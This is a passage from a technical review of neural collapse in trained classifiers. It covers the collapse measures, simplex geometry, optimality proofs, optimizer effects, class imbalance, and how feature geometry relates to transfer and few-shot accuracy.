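where $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only along the directions where it isn't zero. In effect, the formula divides the variance within classes by the variance between them, direction by direction, and adds up the results. It ignores directions in which the class means don't differ. A network could therefore score zero while images of one class still varied in ways that have nothing to do with telling the classes apart.

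The class means also spread out evenly. Measured from $\mu_G$, they have equal lengths, and every pair forms the same angle:

$$\cos(\mu_c-\mu_G,\ \mu_j-\mu_G) = -\frac{1}{K-1} \quad \text{for } c \neq j .$$

To measure this property, NC2, one scales the centred means to length 1 and stacks them as the rows of a matrix $M$. The product $MM^\top$ is then a table of the cosines between them, and NC2 is its distance from the ideal table after scaling both to the same size:

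$$\mathrm{NC2} = \left\lVert \frac{MM^\top}{\lVert MM^\top\rVert_F} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{K-1}}\left(I - \tfrac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right)\right\rVert_F .$$

Meanwhile, each weight vector $w_c$ of the linear head becomes a multiple of the centered class mean $\mu_c-\mu_G$, with the same factor for every class. If $W$ has the weight vectors as its rows, this means $W/\lVert W\rVert_F = M/\lVert M\rVert_F$. The corresponding measure, NC3, uses the formula for NC2 with $WM^\top$ in place of $MM^\top$.

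Finally, the head picks the class with the nearest mean:

$$\arg\max_c\,(w_c\cdot h + b_c) = \arg\min_c \lVert h-\mu_c\rVert .$$

NC4 is the share of training images for which the two sides disagree.

### Angles between the class means

Mathematicians call the arrangement of the centred means a simplex equiangular tight frame. A simplex generalises the equilateral triangle and the regular tetrahedron to any number of corners. "Equiangular" means every pair of vectors forms the same angle, and "tight frame" means the vectors are spread evenly across all directions in the space they span.

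The cosine follows from a short calculation. If $K$ vectors have length 1 and the average cosine over all pairs is $a$, the squared length of their sum is $K + K(K-1)a$. A squared length can't be negative, so $a$ can't be lower than $-1/(K-1)$, and at least one pair must have a cosine that high or higher. The simplex is the only arrangement in which no pair has a cosine above this limit, so it makes the smallest angle between any two classes as wide as possible.

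| Classes | Cosine | Angle between centred means |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° |
| 3 | −1/2 | 120° |
| 4 | −1/3 | 109.5° |
| 10 | −1/9 | 96.4° |
| 100 | −1/99 | 90.6° |
| 1,000 | −1/999 | 90.06° |

When the 1,000 classes of ImageNet are as far apart as possible, the angle between any two is barely more than a right angle. Cats are then as far from dogs as from cars, even though they look more like dogs than cars.

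These angles are measured from the average of the class means. Measured from the origin, the features of a ReLU network can't be more than 90° apart, because their entries are never negative. The two measurements are consistent, since subtracting the average from raw class means that have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another turns them into an exact simplex.

### How the head becomes a nearest-mean rule

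The squared distance from a feature vector $h$ to a class mean is

$$\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2 = \lVert h-\mu_G\rVert^2 - 2\,(h-\mu_G)\cdot(\mu_c-\mu_G) + \lVert\mu_c-\mu_G\rVert^2 .$$

The term $\lVert h-\mu_G\rVert^2$ is the same for every class, and so is $\lVert\mu_c-\mu_G\rVert^2$ if the centred means have equal lengths. The nearest mean is then the one with the largest dot product $(h-\mu_G)\cdot(\mu_c-\mu_G)$. If each class's weights are the same positive multiple of its centred mean, the logit is that multiple of the dot product plus $b_c + w_c\cdot\mu_G$. The head and the nearest-mean rule therefore always agree if $b_c + w_c\cdot\mu_G$ is equal for all classes. When the raw means have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another, $w_c\cdot\mu_G$ is zero, so the two rules agree if every constant $b_c$ is zero. This is consistent with the near-zero constants that Park and colleagues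 found in trained networks.

In an example with three classes, the centred means of cat, dog and car are at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the weights equal the means. A feature vector at (0.3, 0.6) has logits of 0.30 for cat, 0.37 for dog and −0.67 for car, and its squared distances to the means are 0.85, 0.71 and 2.79. Dog has both the largest logit and the nearest mean. If the cat mean and its weights double in length, the weights are still aligned with the means, but the longer cat weights raise the cat logit to 0.60. The head then predicts cat, even though the dog mean is still much nearer.

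Collapse also makes the margins equal. All training images of a class have the same feature vector, and the correct class's score exceeds that of every other class by the same amount. As a result, no training image is a borderline case, and none of the wrong classes is closer to being chosen than the others.

### Why a symmetric arrangement minimises the loss

Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed a simplified model that most of the theory now uses. It drops the images and all the layers before the head, and treats the feature vectors of the training images as free variables that training can set to anything. The justification is that modern networks have so many weights that they can give almost any output on a finite training set. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*,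 studied the version closest to ordinary training. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{c,i}\mathcal{L}(Wh_{c,i}+b,\ c) + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert_F^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\lVert H\rVert_F^2 + \frac{\lambda_b}{2}\lVert b\rVert^2$$

over the weights $W$, the features $H$ and the constants $b$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss and the $\lambda$s set the strength of the penalties.

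The penalties represent weight decay. Without them the problem has no solution, because once all the training images are classified correctly, making the features or the weights longer always lowers the loss further. Real weight decay penalises the weights of all layers but not the features. Zhu and colleagues argue that this has nearly the same effect, since small weights in the earlier layers can't produce long feature vectors from bounded inputs.

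*On the Emergence of Simplex Symmetry in the Final and Penultimate Layers* (E and Wojtowytsch, 2020) explains that replacing each feature vector by its class mean never raises the average loss, because the loss is convex in the logits. The replacement also lowers the penalty on length. Suppose two images in a two-class problem have margins of 1 and 3. Their losses are 0.313 and 0.049, which average 0.181. If both had a margin of 2, each would have a loss of 0.127. The average is lower with equal margins because raising a margin from 1 to 2 reduces the loss by more than lowering one from 3 to 2 increases it.

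The same reasoning applies to the margins between the correct class's logit and those of the incorrect classes. If the margins over two incorrect classes are 1 and 3, the loss is 0.349. If both are 2, the loss is 0.240. For a given average margin, equal margins give the lowest loss, and the calculation with $-1/(K-1)$ limits how large the average can be for vectors of a given length. Only the simplex has both equal margins and the largest average. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) uses these two steps in a compact proof for vectors of length 1. The weights line up with the features because the dot product of two vectors of given lengths is largest when they point the same way. Misaligned weights would have to be longer to produce the same logits.

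Zhu and colleagues prove that every global minimum of the free-features model is a collapsed simplex with aligned weights and equal constants. Their proof assumes that the classes are the same size and that the feature vector has at least as many entries as there are classes.

This argument does not depend on what the images show, and Zhu and colleagues also saw collapse in networks trained on random labels. The symmetry comes from the loss, the penalties and the network's freedom to place its features, so collapse on the training set is not evidence that the network has learned what cats look like.

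### Optimal solutions of complete networks

A network too simple to place its features freely may be unable to collapse. E and Wojtowytsch give an example with three points on a line, where the outer two belong to one class and the middle one to another. A network with one hidden layer can't choose its outputs at the three points independently, so the free-features argument doesn't apply. Deep networks raise a subtler problem, because the sum of squared weights needed to produce a feature arrangement depends on the images the network must map to it, and the arrangement with the smallest sum might not be a simplex.

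*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that this difficulty fades with depth. The networks it considers are made of residual blocks, each of which adds its output to its input, with a normalisation step that fixes the length of the result. The proof relies on the fact that the penalty on squared weights shrinks when a change is spread over many blocks. Suppose a network has to multiply a number by 2.72, and each block multiplies it by $1+x$, where $x$ is the block's weight. With one block, $x$ must be 1.72 and its square is 2.96. With ten blocks, each needs only 0.105, and the squares add up to 0.11. With a hundred blocks, they add up to 0.01. A deep enough network can therefore move every training image to its ideal place with almost no penalty, so only the penalty on the head matters. The full problem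 then becomes a free-features problem with a fixed feature length, and its solution is the simplex.

For a finite network, the theorem implies approximate collapse at every global optimum. The distance from exact collapse is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of blocks, so four times as many blocks roughly halve it. The theorem assumes that classes are the same size and that identical training inputs have the same label. The second assumption excludes language model pretraining, in which the same text can have many continuations. Súkeník and colleagues don't expect collapse there.

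A more serious restriction is that the result for ordinary, constant weight decay covers only blocks with one linear layer, whereas the blocks of ResNet-18 have two. In the example, a two-layer block multiplies by $1+x^2$, and the squared weights add up to about 2 however many blocks there are. Súkeník and colleagues still prove collapse for such networks, but only if weight decay is weaker in deeper networks on all layers except the head. They also give a dataset for which collapse fails without that condition. It is therefore still unknown whether a standard ResNet with constant weight decay has a collapsed optimum on real photographs.

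They also trained networks of 2 to 34 blocks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of film reviews, for 5,000 passes through the data. The measures of collapse improved with depth, as the theory predicts for optimal solutions, although training is not guaranteed to find them.

### What training reaches

Zhu and colleagues studied whether training reaches the best possible solution in the free-features model. They showed that if the feature vector has more entries than there are classes, the loss has no local minima except the global ones. At any other point where the slope is zero, some direction leads further down, and gradient descent from a random start almost always finds it. They concluded that the choice of training algorithm should hardly matter, and three algorithms did produce collapse in ResNet-18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

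*Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3,900 training runs, mostly with two nine-layer convolutional networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The study compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights a small step down the slope of the loss, with several other algorithms, including Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, and AdamW, a common variant. Adam adds weight decay to the slope before rescaling it, while AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step. Networks trained with SGD or Adam showed neural collapse, but those trained with AdamW did not.

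Collapse requires each channel's weights to sum to zero over the classes, because the weights align with the centred class means, which themselves sum to zero. Zhao and colleagues used this condition in their proofs. Under SGD, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss always sums to zero over the classes, and weight decay steadily removes any initial sum in the weights. An algorithm that rescales each weight's step separately breaks this balance. In the extreme case, the algorithm keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so one strong push up for the true class and $K-1$ weak pushes down for the others become equally strong and no longer cancel. For this case, with features fixed in a simplex, Zhao and colleagues prove that the sum settles at a nonzero value if weight decay is a separate step. If weight decay is part of the gradient, a suitable schedule of shrinking steps brings the sum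 back to zero.

The claim that AdamW prevents collapse needs a qualification, based on the paper's own best runs. For each algorithm, the table shows the run with the best-aligned weights among those with more than 99% training accuracy. Lower values mean stronger collapse.

| Algorithm | Spread within classes (NC1) | Distance of means from simplex (NC2) | Misalignment of weights (NC3) |
|---|---|---|---|
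| SGD | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

In its best run, AdamW produced classes as tight and means as evenly spread as the other algorithms did, and failed only on the weights. Part of that failure may not affect classification, because weight vectors that don't sum to zero only shift all the logits equally. In more typical runs, AdamW's features were also worse. With a common setup on FashionMNIST, its NC1 ended at 0.20 and its NC2 at 0.54, compared with 0.04 and 0.29 for Adam.

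Zhu and colleagues did not include AdamW in their comparison. Their theorem doesn't cover it either, because AdamW applies weight decay separately and rescales its steps, so it does not follow the slope of the penalised loss. Training loss alone doesn't determine the geometry. Zhao and colleagues show two SGD runs that differed only in momentum (the share of the previous step carried into the next) and ended with almost the same loss but clearly different degrees of collapse.

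They also found that the measures never reach zero in practice and that their typical size depends on the network and the dataset, so neural collapse is a matter of degree. The head agreed with the nearest-mean rule whenever training accuracy was close to 100%, whether or not the other properties held, so this agreement (NC4) on training images is weak evidence of collapse.

All the measures fell only when training used some weight decay. In theory, training can lead to collapse without it, given unlimited time. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) proves this for networks with one hidden layer trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. While the weights are still tiny, the hidden units turn towards the data, and the features of different classes become perpendicular. Later, training widens the margins,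 and the features of each class line up along a single direction.

The result is a weaker form of collapse, in which the feature vectors of a class share a direction but differ in length, because one hidden layer can't make their lengths equal. The proof also requires that any two inputs form an acute angle if they belong to the same class and an obtuse angle if they don't. Photographs generally don't meet this condition, although Min and colleagues found that some simple real data come close.

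Activations after ReLU are never negative, so two feature vectors can be at right angles, with a dot product of zero, only if no channel is active in both. In a network that collapses in this way, each class therefore activates a set of channels that no other class activates.

*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* rejects the hypothesis that ordinary networks collapse, on the ground that features in deep networks still vary within classes. Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers examine different images. Collapse concerns training images after long training, and *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* reports that it does not hold for test images even in a standard example, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

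### More classes than the simplex has room for

A simplex with $K$ corners needs $K-1$ dimensions. ResNet-50 has 2,048 feature dimensions, enough for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but ResNet-18 has only 512. Alcala and colleagues worked out the best arrangement when the number of classes is between $d+2$ and $2d$, where $d$ is the number of feature dimensions. For 512 dimensions, this range is 514 to 1,024 classes, so it includes ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

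They call this range the orthoplex regime, after the shape formed by the $2d$ points one unit from the origin along each axis in both directions. In three dimensions, the orthoplex is the octahedron. Once there are at least $d+2$ classes, some pair of class vectors must form an angle of 90° or less. Alcala and colleagues prove that the best arrangements are exactly those in which no angle is smaller than 90°. The best arrangements are those that maximize the smallest distance between any weight vector and a mixture of the others. The features again coincide with the weights of their class.

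Classes cannot all be equally spaced when the feature space has fewer dimensions than the number of classes minus one. Five classes in three dimensions form two triangular pyramids joined at the base, with angles of 90°, 120° and 180° between classes. Six classes in four dimensions can form two triangles in perpendicular planes, or a tetrahedron plus two classes pointing in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. The smallest angle is 90° in both arrangements, so which one has the lower loss depends on the other pairs of classes. The tetrahedron arrangement has the lower loss when the softmax temperature is low, which corresponds to long feature vectors and confident predictions, and the two triangles have the lower loss when it is high.

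When there are many classes, an optimal arrangement loses very little separation in fewer dimensions. With unit vectors and $K$ classes, the distance from a class to the nearest mixture of the others is $K/(K-1)$ in a simplex and 1 in the orthoplex regime. For 1,000 classes, halving the number of dimensions from about 1,000 to about 500 therefore reduces this distance only from about 1.001 to 1. The theorem is about free features without constants or ReLU, so it is only a guide to what a real ResNet-18 would do.

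### Classes of unequal size

All the symmetry arguments assume that each class has the same number of training images. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) summarises what the free-features theory predicts when the numbers differ. The features of each class still shrink to a point, but the lengths and directions of the class means and weights depend on how many images each class has. Some pairs of classes end up further apart than others, and the head no longer reduces to the nearest-mean rule, which relies on equal lengths.

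Strong imbalance can make the weight vectors of all the small classes identical, which researchers call minority collapse. If there are only two class sizes, this happens at the minimum of the loss when the ratio of large to small exceeds a certain threshold. Roughly, every image of a large class pushes the weights of all the small classes in the same direction, away from itself. With enough such images, this shared push outweighs the effect of the few images that would pull the small classes apart. With identical weights and constants, two small classes have the same logit for every image, so the margin between them is always zero, however well the earlier layers could have told them apart.

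Minority collapse also occurs with losses other than cross-entropy. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves it for contrastive learning, which trains features directly by pulling images of one class together and pushing other images away. The proof covers one large class and any number of equally small ones, again above a threshold.

### Correlations between units

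The four properties describe where the feature vectors are, but not how the units vary together. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) studied this in fully connected networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units. For each class, they calculated the correlation between every pair of units in a layer over that class's training images. They then compared these correlation patterns between classes and between two random halves of the same class.

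The last hidden layer collapsed by the usual measures. On MNIST, for instance, NC1 fell from 1.25 to 0.004. But the difference between the correlation patterns of two halves of one class grew to between 14 and 242 times its value before training, depending on the dataset. The patterns of different classes also moved further apart, by very unequal amounts.

This probably doesn't contradict the collapse of the features. A correlation measures how two units vary together relative to the spread of each, however small. When the images of a class have nearly identical features, the correlations describe the tiny differences that remain, which may well be erratic.

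Much of the difference between classes came from units that had become silent for a class, meaning that none of its training images activated them. Before training, between 14% and 21% of the layer's units were silent for the average class. By the end, the figure was 24% on CIFAR-10, 26% on MNIST, 29% on FashionMNIST and 56% on CIFAR-100. Most of these units were silent for some classes and active for others, and on CIFAR-100 this was true of practically every unit in the layer. When Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto kept only the units that were silent for fewer than a fifth of the classes, variation within classes still grew, but the distance between classes only returned to about its starting value on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

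The silent units fit the prediction that each class in a ReLU network has its own set of active channels, although the sets still overlapped here. The experiments used only fully connected ReLU networks and a squared-error loss, and they didn't vary the weight decay. Units fell silent during the same phase of training in which the features collapsed, but the experiments don't show that one caused the other.

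## Does tighter grouping of classes predict accuracy on new data?

Neural collapse concerns the images a network was trained on, but people use classifiers on new ones. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* that a network could place its training images in a perfect simplex and still send test images to the wrong class means. Tight grouping of the training images therefore can't guarantee accuracy on new images, but the two might still be correlated. Researchers have tested this on new images of the training classes, damaged images and classes absent from training, with different results.

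### Collapse on training images and on test images

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) distinguishes two claims that earlier work often conflated. Train collapse means that the feature vectors of all training images in a class approach a single point as training continues indefinitely. Test collapse concerns new images and has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, the feature vector of every new image approaches one of $K$ points, where $K$ is the number of classes, though not necessarily the point for its own class. In the strong form, it approaches the point for the image's most probable class. Both definitions require this to hold for training sets of every size.

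Strong test collapse is practically impossible under this definition, since a network trained on ten images would have to classify all new images as well as any classifier could. Weak test collapse is possible at any level of accuracy, because one can add layers to any trained classifier that turn its decision into a vector with a 1 for the predicted class and zeros elsewhere. The new features take only $K$ values, and the predictions don't change. Accuracy doesn't require collapse either. A network that sees each training image at most once won't collapse, yet it can be as accurate as one that has trained to zero error.

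Hui and colleagues measured collapse by the ratio of variance within classes to variance between classes. They trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks for 80,000 steps on five collections of small images. The ratio for training images fell close to zero in most cases, with exceptions such as VGG on CIFAR-10. The ratio for test images did not become negligible for any network on any collection.

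Hui and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. With more training images, the test images formed tighter groups and the training images looser ones, so the networks with the tightest training groups were the least accurate. The training groups loosened partly because every run stopped at the same training loss. The researchers expect that the training ratio would reach zero for every training set size if training were unlimited. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from the tighter test groups of the more accurate networks. Features that scatter widely produce noisy decisions, so almost any gain in accuracy will bring less scatter.

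For many networks, the contrast between training and test images is smaller because the training images haven't collapsed either. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that the ratio in Papyan, Han and Donoho's original measurements ranged from about 0.0001 on MNIST to above 1 on a subset of ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports no strong evidence of collapse within the usual length of training for ResNet-50 on two photograph collections or the language model BERT on two text collections. The values for training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

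### New classes with few labelled images

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse does extend to new images, and even to new classes. They compare two classes at a time. Let $\sigma_i^2$ be the average squared distance of the images of class $i$ from their mean $\mu_i$. Their measure is

$$V_{ij} = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}{2\,\lVert \mu_i - \mu_j\rVert^2} .$$

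If both classes have an average squared distance of 1 and their means are 5 apart, $V$ is 0.04.

An average over $m$ training images usually differs from the true average by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$. Galanti and colleagues use this to show that, with enough training images and class means that stay apart, $V$ for new images of two classes can't be much higher than $V$ for the training images. (*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves a limit of the same order for the spread within a class.) They then treat classes as data points. If the training classes and the new classes are drawn at random from the same pool, the average $V$ over $l$ training classes predicts the average $V$ between new classes, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{l}$.

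A small $V$ between the new classes in turn limits the errors of the nearest-mean rule. With $k$ new classes and $n$ labelled images of each to estimate the means, its expected error is at most

$$16\,(k-1)\,V\left(1+\tfrac{1}{n}\right).$$

For five classes with five images each, the limit on the error rate is about $77V$. Random guessing is wrong 80% of the time, so the limit is informative only if $V$ is below about 0.01. If we assume that each class spreads equally in all directions, $V$ only needs to be below about 0.06 for a feature vector with 256 entries.

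Galanti and colleagues trained networks on 5 to 60 classes from four image collections and froze them. They then fitted a new linear head to a few images from five unseen classes, and repeated this for 100 random choices of classes. With five labelled images per class, a wide ResNet correctly classified 72.0% of new images on Mini-ImageNet (100 ImageNet classes with smaller pictures) and 81.5% on CIFAR-FS, a version of CIFAR-100. This accuracy was competitive with many methods designed to learn from few examples. During training, $V$ fell for both training and test images of the training classes. Networks trained on more classes also had a lower $V$ between new classes and higher accuracy on them. But $V$ remained much larger for new classes than for training classes, except on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters.

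A year later, in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, Galanti, György and Hutter (2022) withdrew part of the argument. They note that the average $V$ between new classes can be enormous even when errors are rare, because a few pairs of classes with nearly identical means are enough to inflate it. If the pool of classes is infinite, the average can be infinite too. They no longer claim that collapse extends to new classes, only that the accuracy of the nearest-mean rule does. This is a weaker claim, because every image can be closer to its own class mean than to any other without being very close to it. They describe their new bounds as typically loose and as a proof of concept.

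### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the dispute is about what counts as collapse. Hui and colleagues fix the number of training images and consider unlimited training time, so any remaining spread among test images counts as a failure to collapse. Galanti and colleagues let the numbers of images and classes grow, and they treat a shrinking spread as evidence that collapse extends to new data. The measurements are compatible, since both groups found that test images group more tightly under better conditions without reaching zero spread.

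The substantive disagreement is over whether collapse makes features more useful for a new task. Hui and colleagues imagine a network that has learned to sort the ten CIFAR-10 classes into animals and objects. If its features collapse completely, even on new images, every image produces one of only two feature vectors. A new head that has to name all ten classes can assign only one class to each vector, so it will be right on at most 20% of the images.

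They tested a milder version by training ResNet-18 on eight CIFAR-10 classes merged into two groups and saving the network at several points. They then retrained each saved copy on the original eight classes, using different images. Copies that were more collapsed before retraining were less accurate afterwards. A fully connected network that first learned to tell odd digits from even ones showed the same pattern. However, the copies came from different stages of the same kind of run, so the more collapsed ones had presumably also trained for longer, and collapse may not have caused their lower accuracy.

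The experiments also used different kinds of new classes. The Hui experiment used subdivisions of the old classes, and collapse removes the differences between such subdivisions. The Galanti experiments used separate classes from the same pool, and the theory behind them guarantees little for a network trained on only two classes.

In Galanti and colleagues' experiments, tight grouping went with accuracy when they measured both on the same classes, but tight grouping of the training classes was a poor guide to accuracy on new ones. As they increased the number of training classes, $V$ among those classes rose, yet accuracy on new classes improved. Smaller learning rates produced tighter training classes but looser new classes and generally worse few-shot accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting. In runs with 64 training classes and a decreasing learning rate, accuracy on new classes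 peaked at about the time $V$ between those new classes was lowest, and later fell slightly as it rose again.

### Manifold capacity

Ratios such as $V$ measure how far a class spreads but not in how many directions. Manifold capacity depends on both. A class manifold here means the feature vectors of the class together with all the points between them. Including those points doesn't change whether a linear classifier can separate the classes, because its class regions are convex.

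To find the capacity, one splits the classes into two groups, for example one class against the rest, and projects all the manifolds onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions. One then checks whether a flat boundary can separate the two groups, and repeats this with other random subspaces. Separation succeeds more often when the subspace has more dimensions. The critical dimension, $N_{\text{crit}}$, is the smallest number of dimensions at which it succeeds at least half the time. Capacity is the number of classes divided by $N_{\text{crit}}$. A low $N_{\text{crit}}$ means that the classes are often separable even in random subspaces with few dimensions, so the separation doesn't depend on a few well-chosen directions.

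Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, use a formula that expresses this number in terms of the shape of the manifolds:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})} .$$

Here $P$ is the number of classes. The effective dimension $D$ is roughly the number of directions in which a class varies, and the effective radius $R$ is the size of that variation relative to the class centre's distance from the origin. Both measures give more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes, much as a support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes) depends only on the points nearest the gap. It follows from the definitions that the utility $\Psi$ is the share of $N_{\text{crit}}$ that comes from variation within the classes.

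For ten classes with $D = 10$ and $\Psi = 0.9$, $N_{\text{crit}}$ is $100/(0.9 \times 2)$, or about 56, when $R$ is 1, and $100/(0.9 \times 5)$, or about 22, when $R$ is 0.5. Halving the radius therefore reduces the required number of dimensions by more than half. Halving $D$ instead, with $R$ still at 1, would reduce it to about 28.

In practice $\Psi$ probably changes with the radius. With $R = 1$, variation within the classes accounts for 50 of the 56 dimensions, and separating the class centres takes the other 6 or so. With $R = 0.5$, variation within the classes accounts for 20. If separating the centres still took about 6, $N_{\text{crit}}$ would be about 26 and $\Psi$ would be 0.78. If the classes shrank to points, $\Psi$ would approach zero, because the only dimensions left would be those needed to separate the points. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues therefore read a low $\Psi$ as a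 sign of excessive compression, in which the classes have shrunk without becoming correspondingly easier to separate.

### When more feature learning stops helping

A network can fit its training images while barely changing its internal features (lazy learning) or by reorganising them (rich learning). In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) varied a scale factor that moves training from one to the other. In VGG-11 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, richer learning led to higher capacity, measured on test images. They also prove that, after one training step in a network with one hidden layer, capacity increases with step size and test accuracy increases with capacity. The proof applies in the limit of many units and training examples, and does not cover later steps.

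Changes in capacity also do not always show up in accuracy. VGG-11's accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off early in training, while its class manifolds went through at least four stages. They shrank, became more aligned with one another, moved apart, and then stabilized.

To test the features on other classes, Chou, Le and colleagues fitted linear probes for CIFAR-100. Probe accuracy rose as learning became richer, up to a scale factor of around 0.1, but dropped sharply at around 1. Accuracy did not drop on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-10C, which contains CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, changed brightness and other damage. In the richest networks, the CIFAR-100 manifolds became harder to separate, because their radius grew in VGG-11 and their dimension rose in ResNet-18. The richest training thus improved the features for the CIFAR-10 classes but made them less useful for classifying CIFAR-100.

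### Networks with similar accuracy but different features

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues looked for measurements on the training classes that predict how well a network's features will work for new classes. They trained five kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random starts, once with SGD and once with AdamW. All the networks classified more than 99% of the training images and between 88% and 95% of the test images correctly. They also trained ResNets and VGG networks of different depths. They measured transfer by the accuracy of a linear probe on CIFAR-100 or on ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels.

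They correlated this accuracy with measures computed only from CIFAR-10 images:

| Measure on CIFAR-10 | How well it predicted probe accuracy on new classes |
|---|---|
| Test accuracy; share of active channels | Weakly and inconsistently |
| Confidence and similar measures from the logits | Less strongly or less consistently |
| Neural collapse (NC1) | Less strongly or less consistently |
| Numerical rank, from the work on the tunnel effect | Well in most settings, but not in some, such as VGG-19 with SGD |
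| Participation ratio | Strongly across architectures |
| Effective dimension $D$ and utility $\Psi$ | Strongly across architectures |

The participation ratio is a simple estimate of how many directions a class varies in. It is the square of the sum of the variances along the main directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5. Unlike $D$, the ratio ignores where the other classes are, so its success suggests that much of the signal lies in the number of directions and can be measured without the full theory of capacity.

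Networks with higher $D$ and $\Psi$ did better on new classes, even though a lower $D$ in the formula makes the training classes easier to separate. All these networks already separated the CIFAR-10 classes well, so there was little to gain from making those classes even easier to separate. The correlations were similarly strong whether $D$ and $\Psi$ were measured on training images or test images.

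The finding doesn't extend to damaged images of familiar classes. On CIFAR-10C, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, although it wasn't reliable for every kind of damage. Untrained networks have class manifolds of very high dimension and generalise poorly, so comparing dimension makes sense only between networks that have learned the original task about equally well.

### Choosing between published ImageNet networks

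The researchers then tested a rule based on these findings on 20 architectures from PyTorch, each available with two sets of trained weights. The second set, v2, comes from a newer training recipe and has higher ImageNet accuracy. Their rule was to prefer the set with both higher $D$ and higher $\Psi$ on ImageNet images, and to make no prediction unless both differences were larger than the uncertainty of the estimates. They compared the predictions with the accuracy of linear probes on nine other image collections, including pets, flowers, food, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

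Four of the architectures illustrate the range of outcomes:

| Network | Weights | $D$ | $\Psi$ | ImageNet accuracy | Flowers | Cars | Aircraft | Correct predictions out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet Y (1.6GF) | v1 | 11.06 | 0.933 | 77.95% | 87.46% | 53.89% | 42.75% | 8 |
| | v2 | 8.60 | 0.909 | 80.88% | 79.46% | 40.58% | 25.86% | |
| ResNet-152 | v1 | 9.48 | 0.920 | 78.31% | 84.73% | 47.96% | 35.47% | 7 |
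| | v2 | 9.14 | 0.910 | 82.28% | 81.17% | 40.62% | 23.16% | |
| Wide ResNet-50 | v1 | 9.19 | 0.914 | 78.47% | 81.14% | 42.34% | 27.64% | 8 |
| | v2 | 10.59 | 0.925 | 81.60% | 82.29% | 47.50% | 28.03% | |
| ViT-H/14 | v1 | 9.89 | 0.946 | 85.71% | 99.64% | 85.48% | 46.91% | 1 |
| | v2 | 8.32 | 0.907 | 88.55% | 99.64% | 88.88% | 55.17% | |

The rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. The paper reports predictions for 15 architectures, with 14 favouring v1, but its table lists only 14 architectures, with 13 favouring v1. The table's count must be correct, since 14 architectures and nine collections make 126 comparisons.

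The paper reports that choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. That figure matches 67 of the 180 comparisons for all 20 architectures, so it doesn't refer to the same 126 comparisons. On those 126, the table shows 40 wins and one tie for the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy, or about 32%. When both rules are judged on the same comparisons, the geometric rule therefore beat ImageNet accuracy by more than the published figures suggest.

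The geometric rule selected v1 for 13 of the 14 architectures, so always choosing v1 would have done almost as well. It would have been right in 85 comparisons (67%), seven fewer than the rule, with the whole difference coming from Wide ResNet-50. The results are good evidence that ImageNet accuracy is a poor way to choose between these weights, but much weaker evidence that $D$ and $\Psi$ can identify the better set in each case. Something in the newer recipes, such as stronger regularisation, might lower both the dimension and the transfer accuracy. However, the rule's direction came from the CIFAR-10 experiments and still held for most of these much larger networks.

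Other geometric measures, alone or in pairs, were right in 62% to 76% of cases, so a few did slightly better than $D$ and $\Psi$ together. The advantage mattered mainly for frozen features. When Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues retrained whole networks on flowers and cars, both sets of weights reached similar accuracy, although v1 sometimes learned faster.

### Why compression can help one task and hurt another

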